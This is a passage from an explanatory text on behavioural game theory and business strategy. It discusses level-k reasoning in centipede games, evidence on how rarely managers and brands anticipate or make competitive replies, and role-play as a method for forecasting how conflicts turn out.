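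Level-k reasoning is another explanation. The table shows a six-move version from *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) and, for each move, the lowest level at which a player would plan to stop there.

| Move | Player who decides | First player's payoff from a stop here | Second player's payoff from a stop here | Lowest level that plans to stop here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | $4 | $1 | 6 |
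| 2 | Second | $2 | $8 | 5 |
| 3 | First | $16 | $4 | 4 |
| 4 | Second | $8 | $32 | 3 |
| 5 | First | $64 | $16 | 2 |
| 6 | Second | $32 | $128 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | – | $256 | $64 | – |

A level-1 second player expects the first player to stop or continue at random, and so does best to pass until move 6, where stopping pays $128 and passing pays $64. A level-2 first player expects this and stops at move 5. A level-3 second player expects that and stops at move 4. A first player stops at move 1 only at level 6 or higher, and if τ is 1.5, fewer than one player in 200 reaches that level.

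Chess players might be expected to do better, since they practice reasoning about replies. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first move, including all 26 Grandmasters who had the chance. In the paper's laboratory experiment, students who faced chess players stopped at the first move about ten times as often as students who faced each other. Both groups of students could presumably reason equally well, but they expected different things of their opponents.

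Levitt and colleagues copied the field experiment's design as closely as they could at two American chess tournaments in 2008, and got almost the opposite result. They paired 206 players anonymously, in separate rooms. Only 3.9% of the first players stopped at move 1, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. The first players who passed earned $44.85 on average, instead of the $4 they could have taken immediately. One Grandmaster said he would have stopped if the other man had been an enemy who would use the money to hurt him, but he continued because "this man is my friend" and "I can trust him."

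Levitt and colleagues also checked whether these players could reason backwards. In a "race to 100", two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent can't reach 100 and the player can reach it next, whatever the opponent adds. The same logic applies to 80, 70 and so on down to 10. Players don't need to trust the opponent or guess how clever the opponent is. In 57.3% of pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistakes from there. Fifteen players made no errors in two versions of the race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at move 1.

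People who pass in the centipede game may be able to reason backwards, and some of them are also generous. Of the players who reached move 6, 37% passed, giving up a guaranteed $64. Level-k reasoning can't explain that, since even a level-1 player would take the money.

It isn't clear why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Levitt and colleagues suggested that cooperation is common in tournament chess, where players sometimes agree to a draw or to share prize money, but this should apply to Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players too. Both studies still support the behavioural advice to respond to the actual opponent. A first player who is sure the opponent will stop at move 2 should take the $4. Among Levitt and colleagues' players, only about one game in ten ended at move 2, so a plan to pass once and stop at move 3 was worth about $15.

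### How far ahead people look

The centipede game doesn't show whether a player passes because of kindness, calculation or confusion. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, got closer to an answer by recording what information people looked at as they bargained. Two players took turns making offers for up to three rounds, over a sum that started at $5 and halved each time they failed to agree.

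In the last round, the player making the offer can keep almost all of the remaining $1.25. In the second round, the other player must therefore offer about $1.25 of the $2.50 and keep the other $1.25, so a first-round offer of $1.25 should be enough. But the average first offer was $2.11. Players had to open boxes on a computer screen to see how much was at stake in each round, and most did not look at the later amounts in the order, or for the length of time, that backward induction would require.

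Fairness explains only part of this generosity. The working-paper abstract of *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* reports that people offered $1.84 when they knew they were facing a computer that reasoned perfectly and, presumably, didn't care about fairness. After instruction in backward induction, they offered the computer $1.22. Replacing the human opponent with a computer cut the average offer by 27 cents, and teaching people to reason backwards cut it by another 62 cents. When trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers settled about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

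People look too few steps ahead even when the stakes are high. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. In one part, three contestants take turns to spin a wheel once or twice, and the highest total that doesn't exceed $1 wins. The first contestant has to beat both of the others, but Klein Teeselink and colleagues found that many who went first seemed to consider only the next contestant.

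A simplified version, in which the wheel can stop at any amount up to $1, shows why this matters. Suppose the first contestant spins 60 cents. Staying gives a 36% chance of beating the next contestant, while spinning again gives only 26% because the total may go over $1. A contestant who looks only one rival ahead will therefore stay. But spinning again gives a better chance of beating both rivals, 18% compared with 13% for staying. Contestants' choices improved over the decades, as one would expect if later contestants learned from earlier shows.

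### Models of limited foresight

In 1995, Philippe Jehiel proposed a model in which players correctly forecast a fixed number of moves ahead and ignore everything after that. This might describe a manager who knows from experience that a rival matches price cuts within a week but has never thought about what the rival will do next quarter.

In 2013 Teck-Hua Ho and Xuanming Su extended level-k reasoning to games with a sequence of moves. In their model, players choose from a hierarchy of rules, with full backward induction at the top, and use the results of earlier games to improve their guesses about which rules others follow. In centipede experiments, people depart further from backward induction when the game is longer and move closer to it when they play repeatedly, and the model accounts for both patterns.

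In *Cognitive Hierarchies in Extensive Form Games*, Lin and Palfrey (2022) let players learn during a single game. In an ordinary level-k model, a level-2 player is certain that the opponent is at level 1, and so cannot explain a move that a level-1 player would never make. Lin and Palfrey's players start with the cognitive hierarchy model's beliefs about how likely the opponent is to be at each lower level, and revise them after every move.

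If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player in the centipede game starts by thinking there is a 40% chance that the opponent is at level 0 and a 60% chance of level 1. Early in the game, a level-0 opponent passes half the time and a level-1 opponent always passes. After the opponent passes once, the player's estimated chance of facing level 0 drops to 25%, and after a second pass to 14%. A firm could revise its view of a rival in the same way, though it would also have to consider whether the rival had noticed the opportunity it passed up.

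In this model, it also matters whether people decide one move at a time or write down a complete plan in advance. Equilibrium theory usually treats the two as equivalent. Lin (2024), in *Essays in Behavioral Game Theory Solution Concepts*, tested this with a puzzle about two children who can see each other's faces but not their own. Their mother tells them that at least one has a dirty face, and keeps asking whether they know their own face is dirty until one says yes.

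A child who sees a clean face can answer at once, but one who sees a dirty face has to wait and see whether the other child answers. If the other child doesn't, both faces must be dirty. Lin notes that in experiments about 80% to 90% of people get the easy case right, but only about half manage the extra step. In Lin's own experiment, behaviour also changed with how people entered their choices, as the model had predicted. A rival that sets prices in an annual plan might therefore behave differently from one that sets them every week, even if both have the same costs and customers.

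### The cost of overrating a rival

In a 2026 working paper, "The Cost of Strategic Thinking", Nathan Yang, an economist at the University of Illinois, studied firms that overestimate how strategically their rivals think. Moist (2026) describes the paper's model in *When overthinking strategy can cost you*. A level-0 firm follows a rule of thumb, such as expanding when the market grows, and each higher-level firm assumes its rival is exactly one level below it. A firm that overrates its rival may add capacity or open new branches to deter a move the rival was never going to make. It can't recover the money, and the costs continue for years.

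Yang measures the cost of overthinking as the gap between the profit a firm expects, given its beliefs about its rival, and the profit it earns once the rival acts. In the model, this gap can be at least ten times the business the rival would have taken. Most of the cost comes from the first steps, when a firm goes from no strategic reasoning to a little.

A small misjudgement of a rival can become expensive. Suppose a café chain can open an extra shop, at a loss of 2 a year, to keep out a rival that would cost it 5 a year. The shop is worth opening if the rival would otherwise come, but if the rival had no such plan, the chain loses 2 every year for nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, these losses add up to 20. Once the shop is open, believing that the rival is even cleverer might not cost the chain anything more.

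The 20 is four times what the rival would have taken in one year, but well below the 50 it would have taken over the same indefinite period. The period matters because Yang, as Moist quotes him, compares the long-run cost of a miscalculation with the immediate loss of business. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant yearly loss adds up to ten times its yearly amount, so comparing different periods could account for much of the difference.

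Yang's measure detects bad forecasts better than bad decisions. In the entry example, a level-2 firm stays out, expects to earn 0 and does earn 0, so the gap between expected and actual profit is zero. But if its rival was really tossing a coin, the firm has passed up an average profit of 1. Yang suggests that some of the large retailers now closing shops may have spent too aggressively without good reason, but the model is theoretical and doesn't test this.

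Cutler and Staelin, in *When it Pays to Think about the Competition, and When it Doesn't*, used a simulation to compare overestimating a rival's foresight with underestimating it. Two players take turns choosing between two options for up to ten moves, competing for shares of a fixed total. Each sees only a certain number of moves ahead and treats the position at that point as final. Cutler and Staelin generated 2,000 random game trees for each combination of settings. They compared players who correctly judged how many moves ahead their opponent saw with players whose estimate was one move too high or too low.

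Misjudging the opponent's horizon affected only the player with the longer horizon, because the other couldn't see far enough to exploit a more accurate estimate. For the longer-horizon player, accuracy brought the best results, followed by overrating and then underrating. But the higher a player rates an opponent, the more branches of the game tree the player examines. If that effort counts against the results, overrating is always worse than accuracy, while underrating can be the best of all. Underrating is most likely to be best when thinking takes a lot of effort, the opponent is skilled or the first move largely decides the result.

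Leaving aside the effort of thinking, Cutler and Staelin found that overrating an opponent is less harmful than underrating one, whereas Yang found overrating very expensive. Their assumptions explain much of the difference. In Cutler and Staelin's simulation, a player who overrates an opponent only misses chances to exploit that opponent's short-sightedness. Yang's firms spend money on deterrence and can't recover it. A firm deciding whether to build a factory is closer to Yang's case. We can also learn little about price wars from the simulation, because in it one player's loss is always the other's gain.

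### A rival's level is hard to know in advance

The main objection to all this advice is that people don't seem to have a fixed level. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation. Knowing who reasoned more deeply in one family did not help predict who would do so in the other. If this is also true of firms, how deeply a rival reasons when setting prices may reveal little about how it will respond to a new factory.

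A small change to a game can make its solution much harder to find. Levitt and colleagues also had their chess players race to 100 using numbers from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 9. The winning totals then become 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, which are harder to spot than multiples of ten. The share of pairs in which a player found the solution at the first opportunity fell from 57.3% to 12.6%.

A person's apparent level also depends on what they expect of others, as with the students who stopped sooner against chess players. *Reasoning About Bounded Reasoning*, from the Berlin School of Economics, describes work by Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler showing that stopping after a few steps can be perfectly rational for someone who expects others to do the same. A rival that has always behaved like a level-1 firm may therefore be able to reason much further, and might start to do so once it realises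 that someone is exploiting its habits.

The rival's starting rule is also uncertain, and the manager has to get it right as well as the number of steps. A coin toss is a reasonable guess for how a stranger in a laboratory chooses, but a real firm's simplest rule might be to keep last year's price or copy the market leader. In the entry example, if a level-0 firm always enters, a level-1 firm stays out and a level-2 firm enters, which reverses every choice in the original version.

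Crawford and colleagues recommend level-k models mainly for situations without clear precedents, because people who have played similar games many times tend to move towards equilibrium. They also call for more research on how stable the estimates are across different kinds of games. Economists have estimated depth of reasoning in telephone and electricity firms from records of past decisions, but a manager facing a new kind of contest doesn't have such records.

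## The case for giving rivals' replies little weight

Estimating how many steps a rival thinks through takes time and records that few firms have, and most managers don't try. When they set a price or launch a product, they mainly consider their own costs, targets and customers. This may be sensible, though game theorists tend to see it as a mistake. If rivals usually don't respond to a move, or if nobody can predict which moves they will respond to, a manager loses little by studying customers instead.

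The price-cut example shows when the habit works. Over a single period, firm A does better by cutting its price if the chance that B matches is below 50%, so its manager needs only a rough idea of how often firms like B match a cut.

### What managers say they consider

In *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, a working paper published in a journal two years later, Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2003) examined how often managers think about rivals' replies. A manager can describe a rival, for instance by listing its strengths and past moves, or forecast what it will do next for its own reasons. Montgomery and colleagues reserved the term "strategic competitive reasoning" for the harder task of predicting how the rival will react to the manager's own move.

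In the first study, business students who did not know the purpose of the research interviewed managers who had changed a price or worked on a new product in the previous year. They asked what the key considerations had been, and then what questions the manager would ask before making a similar move today. Neither question mentioned competitors. The 101 complete interviews covered 57 pricing decisions and 44 new products. Few of these firms were sheltered from competition. On average, the managers counted more than three serious competitors, and 44% said that rivals in their market reacted swiftly.

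In the second study, 47 executives on a university programme answered a similar question. They were playing Markstrat3, a computer simulation in which teams run competing companies, and each said what they would consider before cutting a price, raising an advertising budget or choosing a market for a new product. Rivals' actions strongly affect each team's results, so the executives had good reason to think about them. The table shows the percentage who mentioned each factor.

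| Decision | Internal factors | Customers | Rivals in any way | Rivals' past or current behaviour | Rivals' future moves | Rivals' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price change, as recalled | 83 | 53 | 74 | 58 | 11 | 5 |
| Price change, if made today | 73 | 53 | 62 | 33 | 11 | 18 |
| New product, as recalled | 80 | 75 | 66 | 57 | 7 | 2 |
| New product, if made today | 77 | 61 | 55 | 48 | 2 | 5 |
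| Simulation: price cut | 94 | 98 | 95 | 55 | 23 | 17 |
| Simulation: more advertising | 92 | 94 | 75 | 54 | 21 | 0 |
| Simulation: choice of market | 96 | 90 | 81 | 56 | 21 | 4 |

When Montgomery and colleagues combined the two studies, they found that 89% of managers mentioned internal factors, 82% customers, 56% rivals' past or current behaviour, 16% rivals' future moves and 6% rivals' replies. So managers do look at what rivals charge now, but most then reason as if those prices won't change, much as Cournot's spring owners did.

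Of the 57 managers who had changed a price, about three recalled considering how rivals might reply, and about ten said they would do so next time. Several regretted not having done it. They may have learned from experience, or the interview may have prompted them, since people who have just reviewed a past decision tend to be more careful about the next one.

Open questions like these probably undercount how often managers consider rivals' replies, since a manager who assumes rivals will match a price cut may not say so. But most managers also take costs and customers for granted, and they still mentioned them.

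### Why managers leave replies out

For their third study, Montgomery and colleagues showed the combined percentages to 96 other managers and asked them to explain the results. Thirty were experts, either specialists in gathering information about competitors or trustees of the Marketing Science Institute, a research body. The other 66 were executive MBA students who averaged more than eleven years of work experience. The managers rated how well the results matched their expectations and experience at 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the main explanations they gave.

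| Explanation | Experts | Executive MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Internal factors matter more | 90% | 89% |
| The firm's way of making decisions discourages it | 77% | 83% |
| Nobody can resolve the uncertainty about rivals | 83% | 47% |
| Customers matter more | 53% | 53% |
| Information about rivals is hard to analyse | 23% | 8% |
| Information about rivals is hard to get | 20% | 8% |
| Rivals have little effect on one another | 7% | 0% |

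Montgomery and colleagues concluded that managers neglect rivals' replies mainly because they expect little benefit from predicting them, and much less because the work is expensive. This surprised the researchers. When they asked roughly 100 people at research seminars, mostly academics, to guess the result, 46% expected cost to be the main reason and 39% expected low returns.

The categories of cost and benefit overlap. Montgomery and colleagues counted uncertainty as a reason for low returns, but they also traced it partly to the difficulty of getting information, which is a cost. The most popular explanation nearly repeats the question, since the managers had just seen figures in which internal factors came first. The answers about how firms make decisions concern the manager's position more than the firm's profit. The managers described pressure for short-term results, a preference for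 things they could control and a need to justify decisions to colleagues, which is easier to do with a cost estimate than with a guess about a rival, even when the guess matters more to the outcome.

Still, hardly anyone said that rivals were unimportant. The managers accepted that rivals' replies could affect them but doubted that thinking about those replies would help. That doubt is reasonable if forecasts of rivals' replies are poor.

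The consulting firm McKinsey asked executives in 2008 how their companies respond to a competitor's move, and the blog post *McKinsey on Responding to Competition* quotes the firm's summary. Companies generally considered three or fewer options and looked no more than two years ahead, and about half examined no more than one round of countermoves. Many relied on intuition. The most common response was the most obvious one, such as answering a price cut with a price cut, and it often reached the market one or two sales cycles late. The executives said they were satisfied with how their responses had turned out.

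If half looked at one round or less, up to half looked further, which seems far more than the 6% in the interviews. One reason may be that the two surveys covered different situations. A company responding to a rival already has that rival in mind, whereas a company planning its own move may not. Executives may also credit themselves with more foresight when asked about it directly.

McKinsey thought companies could gain an edge by understanding how their competitors really react. The blogger saw this as a sales pitch and wanted evidence that analysing more options in McKinsey's way would earn a company more than McKinsey's fee. That is a fair demand, because neither executives' satisfaction with their own approach nor McKinsey's disapproval of it shows whether it works.

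A later survey, McKinsey's *How companies can understand competitors’ moves*, covered initiatives that companies took for reasons other than a competitor's move. At 82% of companies, the largest initiative of the past year was a logical next step in the existing strategy. Companies that searched for a new initiative took an average of seven months to choose one and another thirteen to carry it out. Price changes were faster, with 56% taking six months or less.

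If replies take nearly as long, a firm can earn a lot before its rival responds, as A did when B was slow to match its price cut. McKinsey advised companies not to spend most of their planning time on everything a competitor might do. But the same figures suggest that a modest effort could achieve a lot, because a rival is fairly easy to watch if it usually takes the next logical step and needs more than a year to do it.

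### How often brands reply

The managers' habit would be easier to defend if rivals rarely replied. Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues (2002), in *Competitive Reactions and the Cross-Sales Effects of Advertising and Promotion*, tested how often rivals reply in 442 categories of supermarket goods in the Netherlands. They used four years of weekly data on sales, prices and advertising, and studied up to three leading brands in each category.

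It is hard to tell a reply from a price cut that the rival would have made anyway. For each pair of brands, Steenkamp and colleagues fitted six equations, one each for the sales, price and advertising of each brand. Each equation used up to eight weeks of past values of all six variables. It also allowed for the season, new products, the number of stores selling the brand, and special displays.

The equations forecast what both brands will do if nothing unusual happens. Steenkamp and colleagues then calculated a second forecast in which brand A, the attacker, unexpectedly cuts its price this week. Brand B's estimated reply is the difference between its two forecasts. If the equations put B's price next week at €2.00 without the attack and €1.90 with it, B's reply that week is a cut of 10 cents. The short-run reply is the total of these weekly differences until they settle down. The long-run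 reply is the level at which they settle, so it is zero if B eventually goes back to its old price.

A reply is retaliation if B cuts its price or advertises more, and accommodation if B raises its price or advertises less. The table shows how often each occurred in the short run. The figures for replies with advertising include only brands that advertised in at least 25 weeks of the four years.

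| Attack | Kind of reply | No reply | Retaliation | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price promotion | Price promotion | 53.7% | 30.4% | 15.9% |
| Price promotion | Advertising | 58.6% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Advertising | Price promotion | 68.3% | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Advertising | Advertising | 53.5% | 37.0% | 9.5% |

Brands therefore most often don't respond to a rival's move, and they respond with a lasting change even less often than with a temporary one. In the long run, 91.4% of price promotions drew no change in the other brand's price, and almost no brand permanently changed its advertising. But counting temporary replies, only a narrow majority of brands didn't respond with the same kind of move. A manager planning a price promotion has nearly an even chance of drawing some response, and about a 30% chance of retaliation.

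Some of these responses may not be the rival's decisions, because brands need a supermarket's cooperation to run a promotion. If a supermarket discounts one coffee this week and another next week, the second discount may look like a reply to the first. The estimates can also miss real replies, because "no reply" means only that the estimated reply was too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. They are also averages over four years, so a brand that ignored nine attacks and hit back hard at the tenth could easily count as passive.

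Rivals often had little reason to respond. In 60.4% of cases, a price promotion had no clear short-run effect on the other brand's sales, and in 20.4% it raised them, perhaps by drawing attention to the whole category. It reduced them in only 19.2% of cases, and did lasting harm in only 1.3%. Steenkamp and colleagues also found that rivals' responses were not the main reason for the lack of harm. In more than half of the cases where a price promotion left the other brand's sales unchanged, that brand had not responded with its own promotion.

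Retaliation seldom worked when an attack had reduced a brand's sales. Averaged over the four combinations of attack and reply, 17% of retaliations to harmful attacks raised the brand's sales, compared with 64% of retaliations to attacks that had helped it. In the journal version, *Competitive reactions to advertising and promotion attacks*, Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues (2005) concluded that doing nothing is often sound and that firms that retaliate often choose a method that doesn't work.

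Peter Leeflang and Dick Wittink had made a similar criticism in a 1996 article on whether managers overreact. They compared brands' responses to one another's moves in a Dutch consumer market with shoppers' responses to the same moves. Most moves drew no reply, but when managers erred, they more often answered a harmless move than ignored a harmful one. Leeflang and Wittink called retaliation with an ineffective weapon "spoiled arms".

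These studies measure a reply's success by its effect on sales, but a reply may have other purposes. As in the models of price wars, a costly reply could be worthwhile if it deters a rival from making further moves for a year. Sales figures also don't measure margins, and a promotion that raises a brand's sales may still lower its profit.

Newer evidence on advertising shows how easily someone could overcount replies. In *Brand Advertising Competition Across Economic Cycles*, Özturan, Deleersnyder and Özsomer (2024) followed television advertising by 105 brands in six kinds of Spanish groceries from 2001 to 2010. When the economy was growing, a brand advertised in 33% of the months that followed a rival's advertising, but the rival's advertising accounted for just one percentage point of that. Their model, which allows for the season, the brand's own promotions and its usual habits, predicts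 that the brand would have advertised in 33.1% of months if the rival had advertised and 32.1% if it had not.

During downturns the same comparison gives 30.8% and 34.5%. Brands that advertised after a rival also bought more airtime than they otherwise would have, 18% more when the economy was good and 24% more in downturns. Özturan and colleagues suggest that a rival's campaign is more threatening when shoppers are spending less, because one brand's gain is then more likely to be another's loss. Their figures describe the effect of one rival at a time. A typical category had more than twenty brands, so small responses to each might add up.

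Özturan and colleagues also cite *Advertising spending patterns and competitor impact* (Gijsenberg and Nijs, 2019) for the finding that brands make advertising decisions mainly for internal reasons and much less in response to competition. This agrees well with what the managers told Montgomery's interviewers.

### What a forecast is worth

Predicting replies is also less useful when rivals rarely reply. Suppose B matches 30% of A's price cuts, close to the share of price promotions in the Dutch data that drew retaliation in kind. Cutting is then worth an average of 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 13 = 11.2 to A, compared with 10 from holding its price, so A should cut.

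Suppose that A hires a forecaster who is right 70% of the time, both when B would match a cut and when it wouldn't. Over 100 decisions, B would match 30 cuts, and the forecaster correctly predicts 21 of those. B would ignore the other 70, but the forecaster wrongly predicts a match in 21 of them. So when the forecaster predicts a match, the chance of one is only 50%, and A earns 10 on average whether it cuts or holds. The forecast never gives A a reason to change its decision, so it is worth nothing. Even a perfect forecaster would raise A's average only from 11.2 to 12.1.

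This may be what the managers in the third study meant when they said the returns were low. Being right 70% of the time isn't enough to overturn a decision that is usually correct anyway.

The same forecaster would be worth having if a reply did more damage. Suppose a matched cut left A with 1 instead of 7. Cutting would then be worth only 9.4 on average, so A would hold without a forecast. With the forecaster, A could cut in the 58 cases out of 100 in which the forecast is no match, hold in the rest, and earn an average of about 10.7 over all 100 decisions. The case for ignoring replies is therefore strongest for small moves that a firm can easily reverse.

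### Whether big moves are different

The Dutch study covered small moves. Steenkamp and colleagues defined a price promotion as a temporary reduction, so a rival can wait for it to end. A lasting change, such as Procter & Gamble's switch in the 1990s from frequent promotions to lower regular prices, is harder to wait out. When Albert Heijn cut its prices in 2003, its main rivals responded within days, although the Dutch grocery trade had seemed passive in the study.

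Even in the Dutch data, more threatening moves seem to have drawn stronger replies. Brands retaliated more strongly with price promotions when the attacker had a large market share and when they had lost more sales to the attack. They were less aggressive when the attacker was much larger, presumably because they could not sustain a long fight. They also retaliated less against supermarkets' own brands than against national brands.

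Holtrop, Wieringa and colleagues (2016), in *Competitive Reactions to Personal Selling*, compared larger and smaller moves directly. They used records in which 1,502 British doctors reported their prescriptions and visits from sales representatives between 1987 and 2006. The study covered 14 active ingredients, each sold under competing brand names, so differences in how well the drugs worked could not explain the results.

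Holtrop and colleagues treated a change in a brand's visits across the whole country as a strategic move, since senior managers set national budgets, and a change within one region as a tactical move by junior managers. They used quarterly data and a method similar to that of Steenkamp and colleagues.

| | National moves | Regional moves |
|---|---|---|
| No short-run reply | 60.6% | 75.7% |
| Retaliation with more visits | 39.4% | 15.2% |
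| Accommodation with fewer visits | 0% | 9.1% |
| Retaliations with a weapon that raised the brand's own sales | 37 of 37 | 72 of 126 |

Brands retaliated more than twice as often against national moves as against regional ones, and more strongly. But six in ten national moves still drew no reply, and the brands that let them pass never lost sales. Brands that let a regional move pass lost sales in 6% of cases. Holtrop and colleagues' findings therefore support both the objection and the managers' habit.

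National totals are steadier than regional ones because random ups and downs in different regions partly cancel out. This makes a reply of the same size easier to detect in the national figures, which could explain some of the gap. Even a nationwide change in the number of sales visits is a much smaller commitment than a new factory or a new line of business. Researchers can't easily collect hundreds of decisions that large, so the evidence is thinnest for the decisions where a reply would matter most.

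### Moves that nobody makes

All these studies have another gap, because they can count replies only to moves that firms actually made. Suppose managers in an industry could make 100 different price cuts, and rivals would match 60 of them. From experience, the managers avoid 50 of the cuts that rivals would match. They make the other 50, and rivals match ten. A researcher would then find a reply rate of 20%, even though rivals would match 60% of possible cuts. A manager who relied on the 20% figure and tried one of the avoided cuts would not expect a reply, but rivals would match it.

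A truce that holds is the extreme case. Nobody cuts, so the data contain no replies at all.

This objection seems to conflict with the interviews. Managers who avoid moves that rivals would punish must have some idea of which moves those are, yet only 6% mentioned replies. They may follow rules whose purpose they no longer think about. A sales director who never undercuts the market leader by more than 5% may have learned the rule from a predecessor who once did and provoked a reply. The director would not mention replies when explaining a price change of 3%, even though fear of a reply had set the limit.

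If that is right, managers can safely give rivals' replies little thought when choosing among the usual moves. The rules would help little with an unfamiliar move, because nobody has experience of it to pass on. No study in this group measured how many moves managers had ruled out beforehand, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Replies that nobody notices

Managers may also think replies are rare because they miss them. In a 1996 article, Bruce Clark and David Montgomery studied teams in a management simulation, where they could compare what rivals had done with what managers believed. According to Montgomery and colleagues, the managers missed 79% of the reactions to their moves, and their firms performed worse as a result.

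Mistakes of this size would distort what managers learn. Suppose rivals reply to half of a firm's moves and its managers notice only 21% of the replies. The managers would see a reply to about one move in ten, and might reasonably conclude that forecasting replies was a waste of time. This could partly explain the low returns that managers reported in the third study. Replies are even easier to overlook in a real market, since a rival may wait several months or respond in a different region or product.

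Clark and Montgomery also looked at the opposite mistake. Managers who saw reactions where there were none did neither better nor worse than others. Montgomery and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer a little paranoia to being caught off guard, though they thought the ideal was to judge rivals accurately. This advice fits poorly with Leeflang and Wittink's complaint about overreaction. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes a manager more watchful, but it does much more if the manager responds by cutting prices or building the kind of unnecessary defences that Yang's model describes.

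The 79% comes from a simulation, and it doesn't undermine the market studies. Steenkamp and colleagues identified replies from sales records, so their findings didn't depend on whether managers had noticed those replies. In those records, slightly more than half of price promotions drew no price response. Clark and Montgomery's result is a better reason for firms to track what happened after their own past moves than to doubt the market studies. Tracking takes less work than forecasting and would show a manager whether their own market is passive.

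The brewer Anheuser-Busch is a common example of a company that misjudged a rival's reply. It launched Eagle Snacks in 1979 and at first sold them mainly through bars and airlines. It later expanded in supermarkets, where Frito-Lay dominated salty snacks. In the early 1990s Frito-Lay cut its costs and prices, improved its products and fought hard for shelf space. Anheuser-Busch closed the business in 1996 and sold four of its factories to Frito-Lay.

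One failure can't show how often such misjudgements happen, and in hindsight it is easy to say that a failed business should have seen the reply coming. Frito-Lay's strongest response came more than ten years after the launch, so a manager who expected no serious reply in 1979 would have been right for most of that time. The expansion in supermarkets was different because it threatened a much larger rival's main source of profit and was expensive to reverse. A manager with little time to think about replies would have done well to spend it on that decision.

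## Which methods best predict a rival's reply

Few managers try to forecast a rival's reply, though a firm about to make a move as costly as Anheuser-Busch's push into supermarkets has good reason to. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, and his fellow academic Kesten Green argue that acting out a conflict predicts its outcome better than analysing it. In their method, simulated interaction, people play the parties and deal with one another until they reach a decision, which serves as the forecast.

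Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes how a New Zealand company used role-play to predict its rivals' behaviour. After the government split up its electricity generator in 1999, Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how companies in the new wholesale market would behave. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They acted so differently from how they believed the companies would act that Contact ignored the result. A Contact manager later told Green that game theory had been no help, and that the role-play "had already foretold the future".

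### Eight conflicts

Green tested the method on real conflicts that had already ended. He started with five in which the parties dealt with each other, and *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three more. He disguised most of the conflicts, gave every forecaster the same description of each, and asked them to pick the parties' actual decision from a short list. Picking at random would have been right 28% of the time on average.

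He found most of the game theorists through the Game Theory Society. They received the descriptions by email and had no time limit. One set of students used only their own judgement. Other students acted the conflicts out. Each received one role and a description of the situation, and had to stay in character while meeting the other parties, formally or in private, usually for up to an hour. In a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, the two sides had to accept a mediator if they had not agreed within 30 minutes, much as the law at the time would have required. At the end, each role-playing group matched its decision to one on the list.

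| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Student role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest: Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| 55% Pay Plan: American football players and team owners | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Distribution Channel: an appliance maker and supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telco Takeover: a telephone company and its takeover target | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
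| Zenith Investment: managers choosing whether to buy steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Personal Grievance: an employee and her manager | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Water Dispute: Iraq and Syria | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses Dispute: nurses and hospital managers | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

The averages give each conflict equal weight and cover 354 forecasts by students using their judgement, 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists, and 105 role-plays. The role-players forecast more accurately than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries.

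In Telco Takeover, the American telephone company Alltel had turned down an offer to buy CenturyTel's mobile business. It then bid for all of CenturyTel at 40% above the share price. CenturyTel's board resisted, and Alltel eventually bought only the mobile business. None of the seven game theorists predicted this outcome, but four of the ten role-plays reached it. In Distribution Channel, an appliance maker proposed to sell its products through supermarkets, and the companies made a long-term commitment. The role-players were right 75% of the time, while just over half the game theorists expected a short trial.

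The role-plays were still wrong in 38% of cases, so a manager shouldn't rely on a single role-play. Green found that the most common outcome among the role-plays was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, whereas the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three. To check whether the game theorists had been nearly right, he had five people rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each possible answer would have been to someone in the conflict. The role-plays averaged 6.6 and the game theorists 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for a random choice.

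Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more. People who know something about conflicts did not expect these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for students' judgement.

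Role-playing is affordable too. Green estimated that writing a description of a conflict takes about a week, and that each role-play with six students then costs as much as an hour of an expert's time. Ten role-plays would therefore cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including the week spent on the description.

### Why acting might beat analysis

Armstrong and Green think role-playing predicts well because it is realistic. An analyst has to imagine the whole chain of replies, while role-players only have to decide what to do next, because other people play the other side and respond. Role-players can also get angry, misunderstand one another or refuse to back down for fear of looking weak, which is hard to include in a game tree.

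Acting a part may also help because it makes people consider the other side's point of view, which they could do without acting. Green and Armstrong tested this in 2011 with nine conflicts. They asked forecasters to think through how each party would see the situation before predicting the decision, a technique they called role thinking. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The interaction between role-players therefore seems to matter more than considering the other side's point of view.

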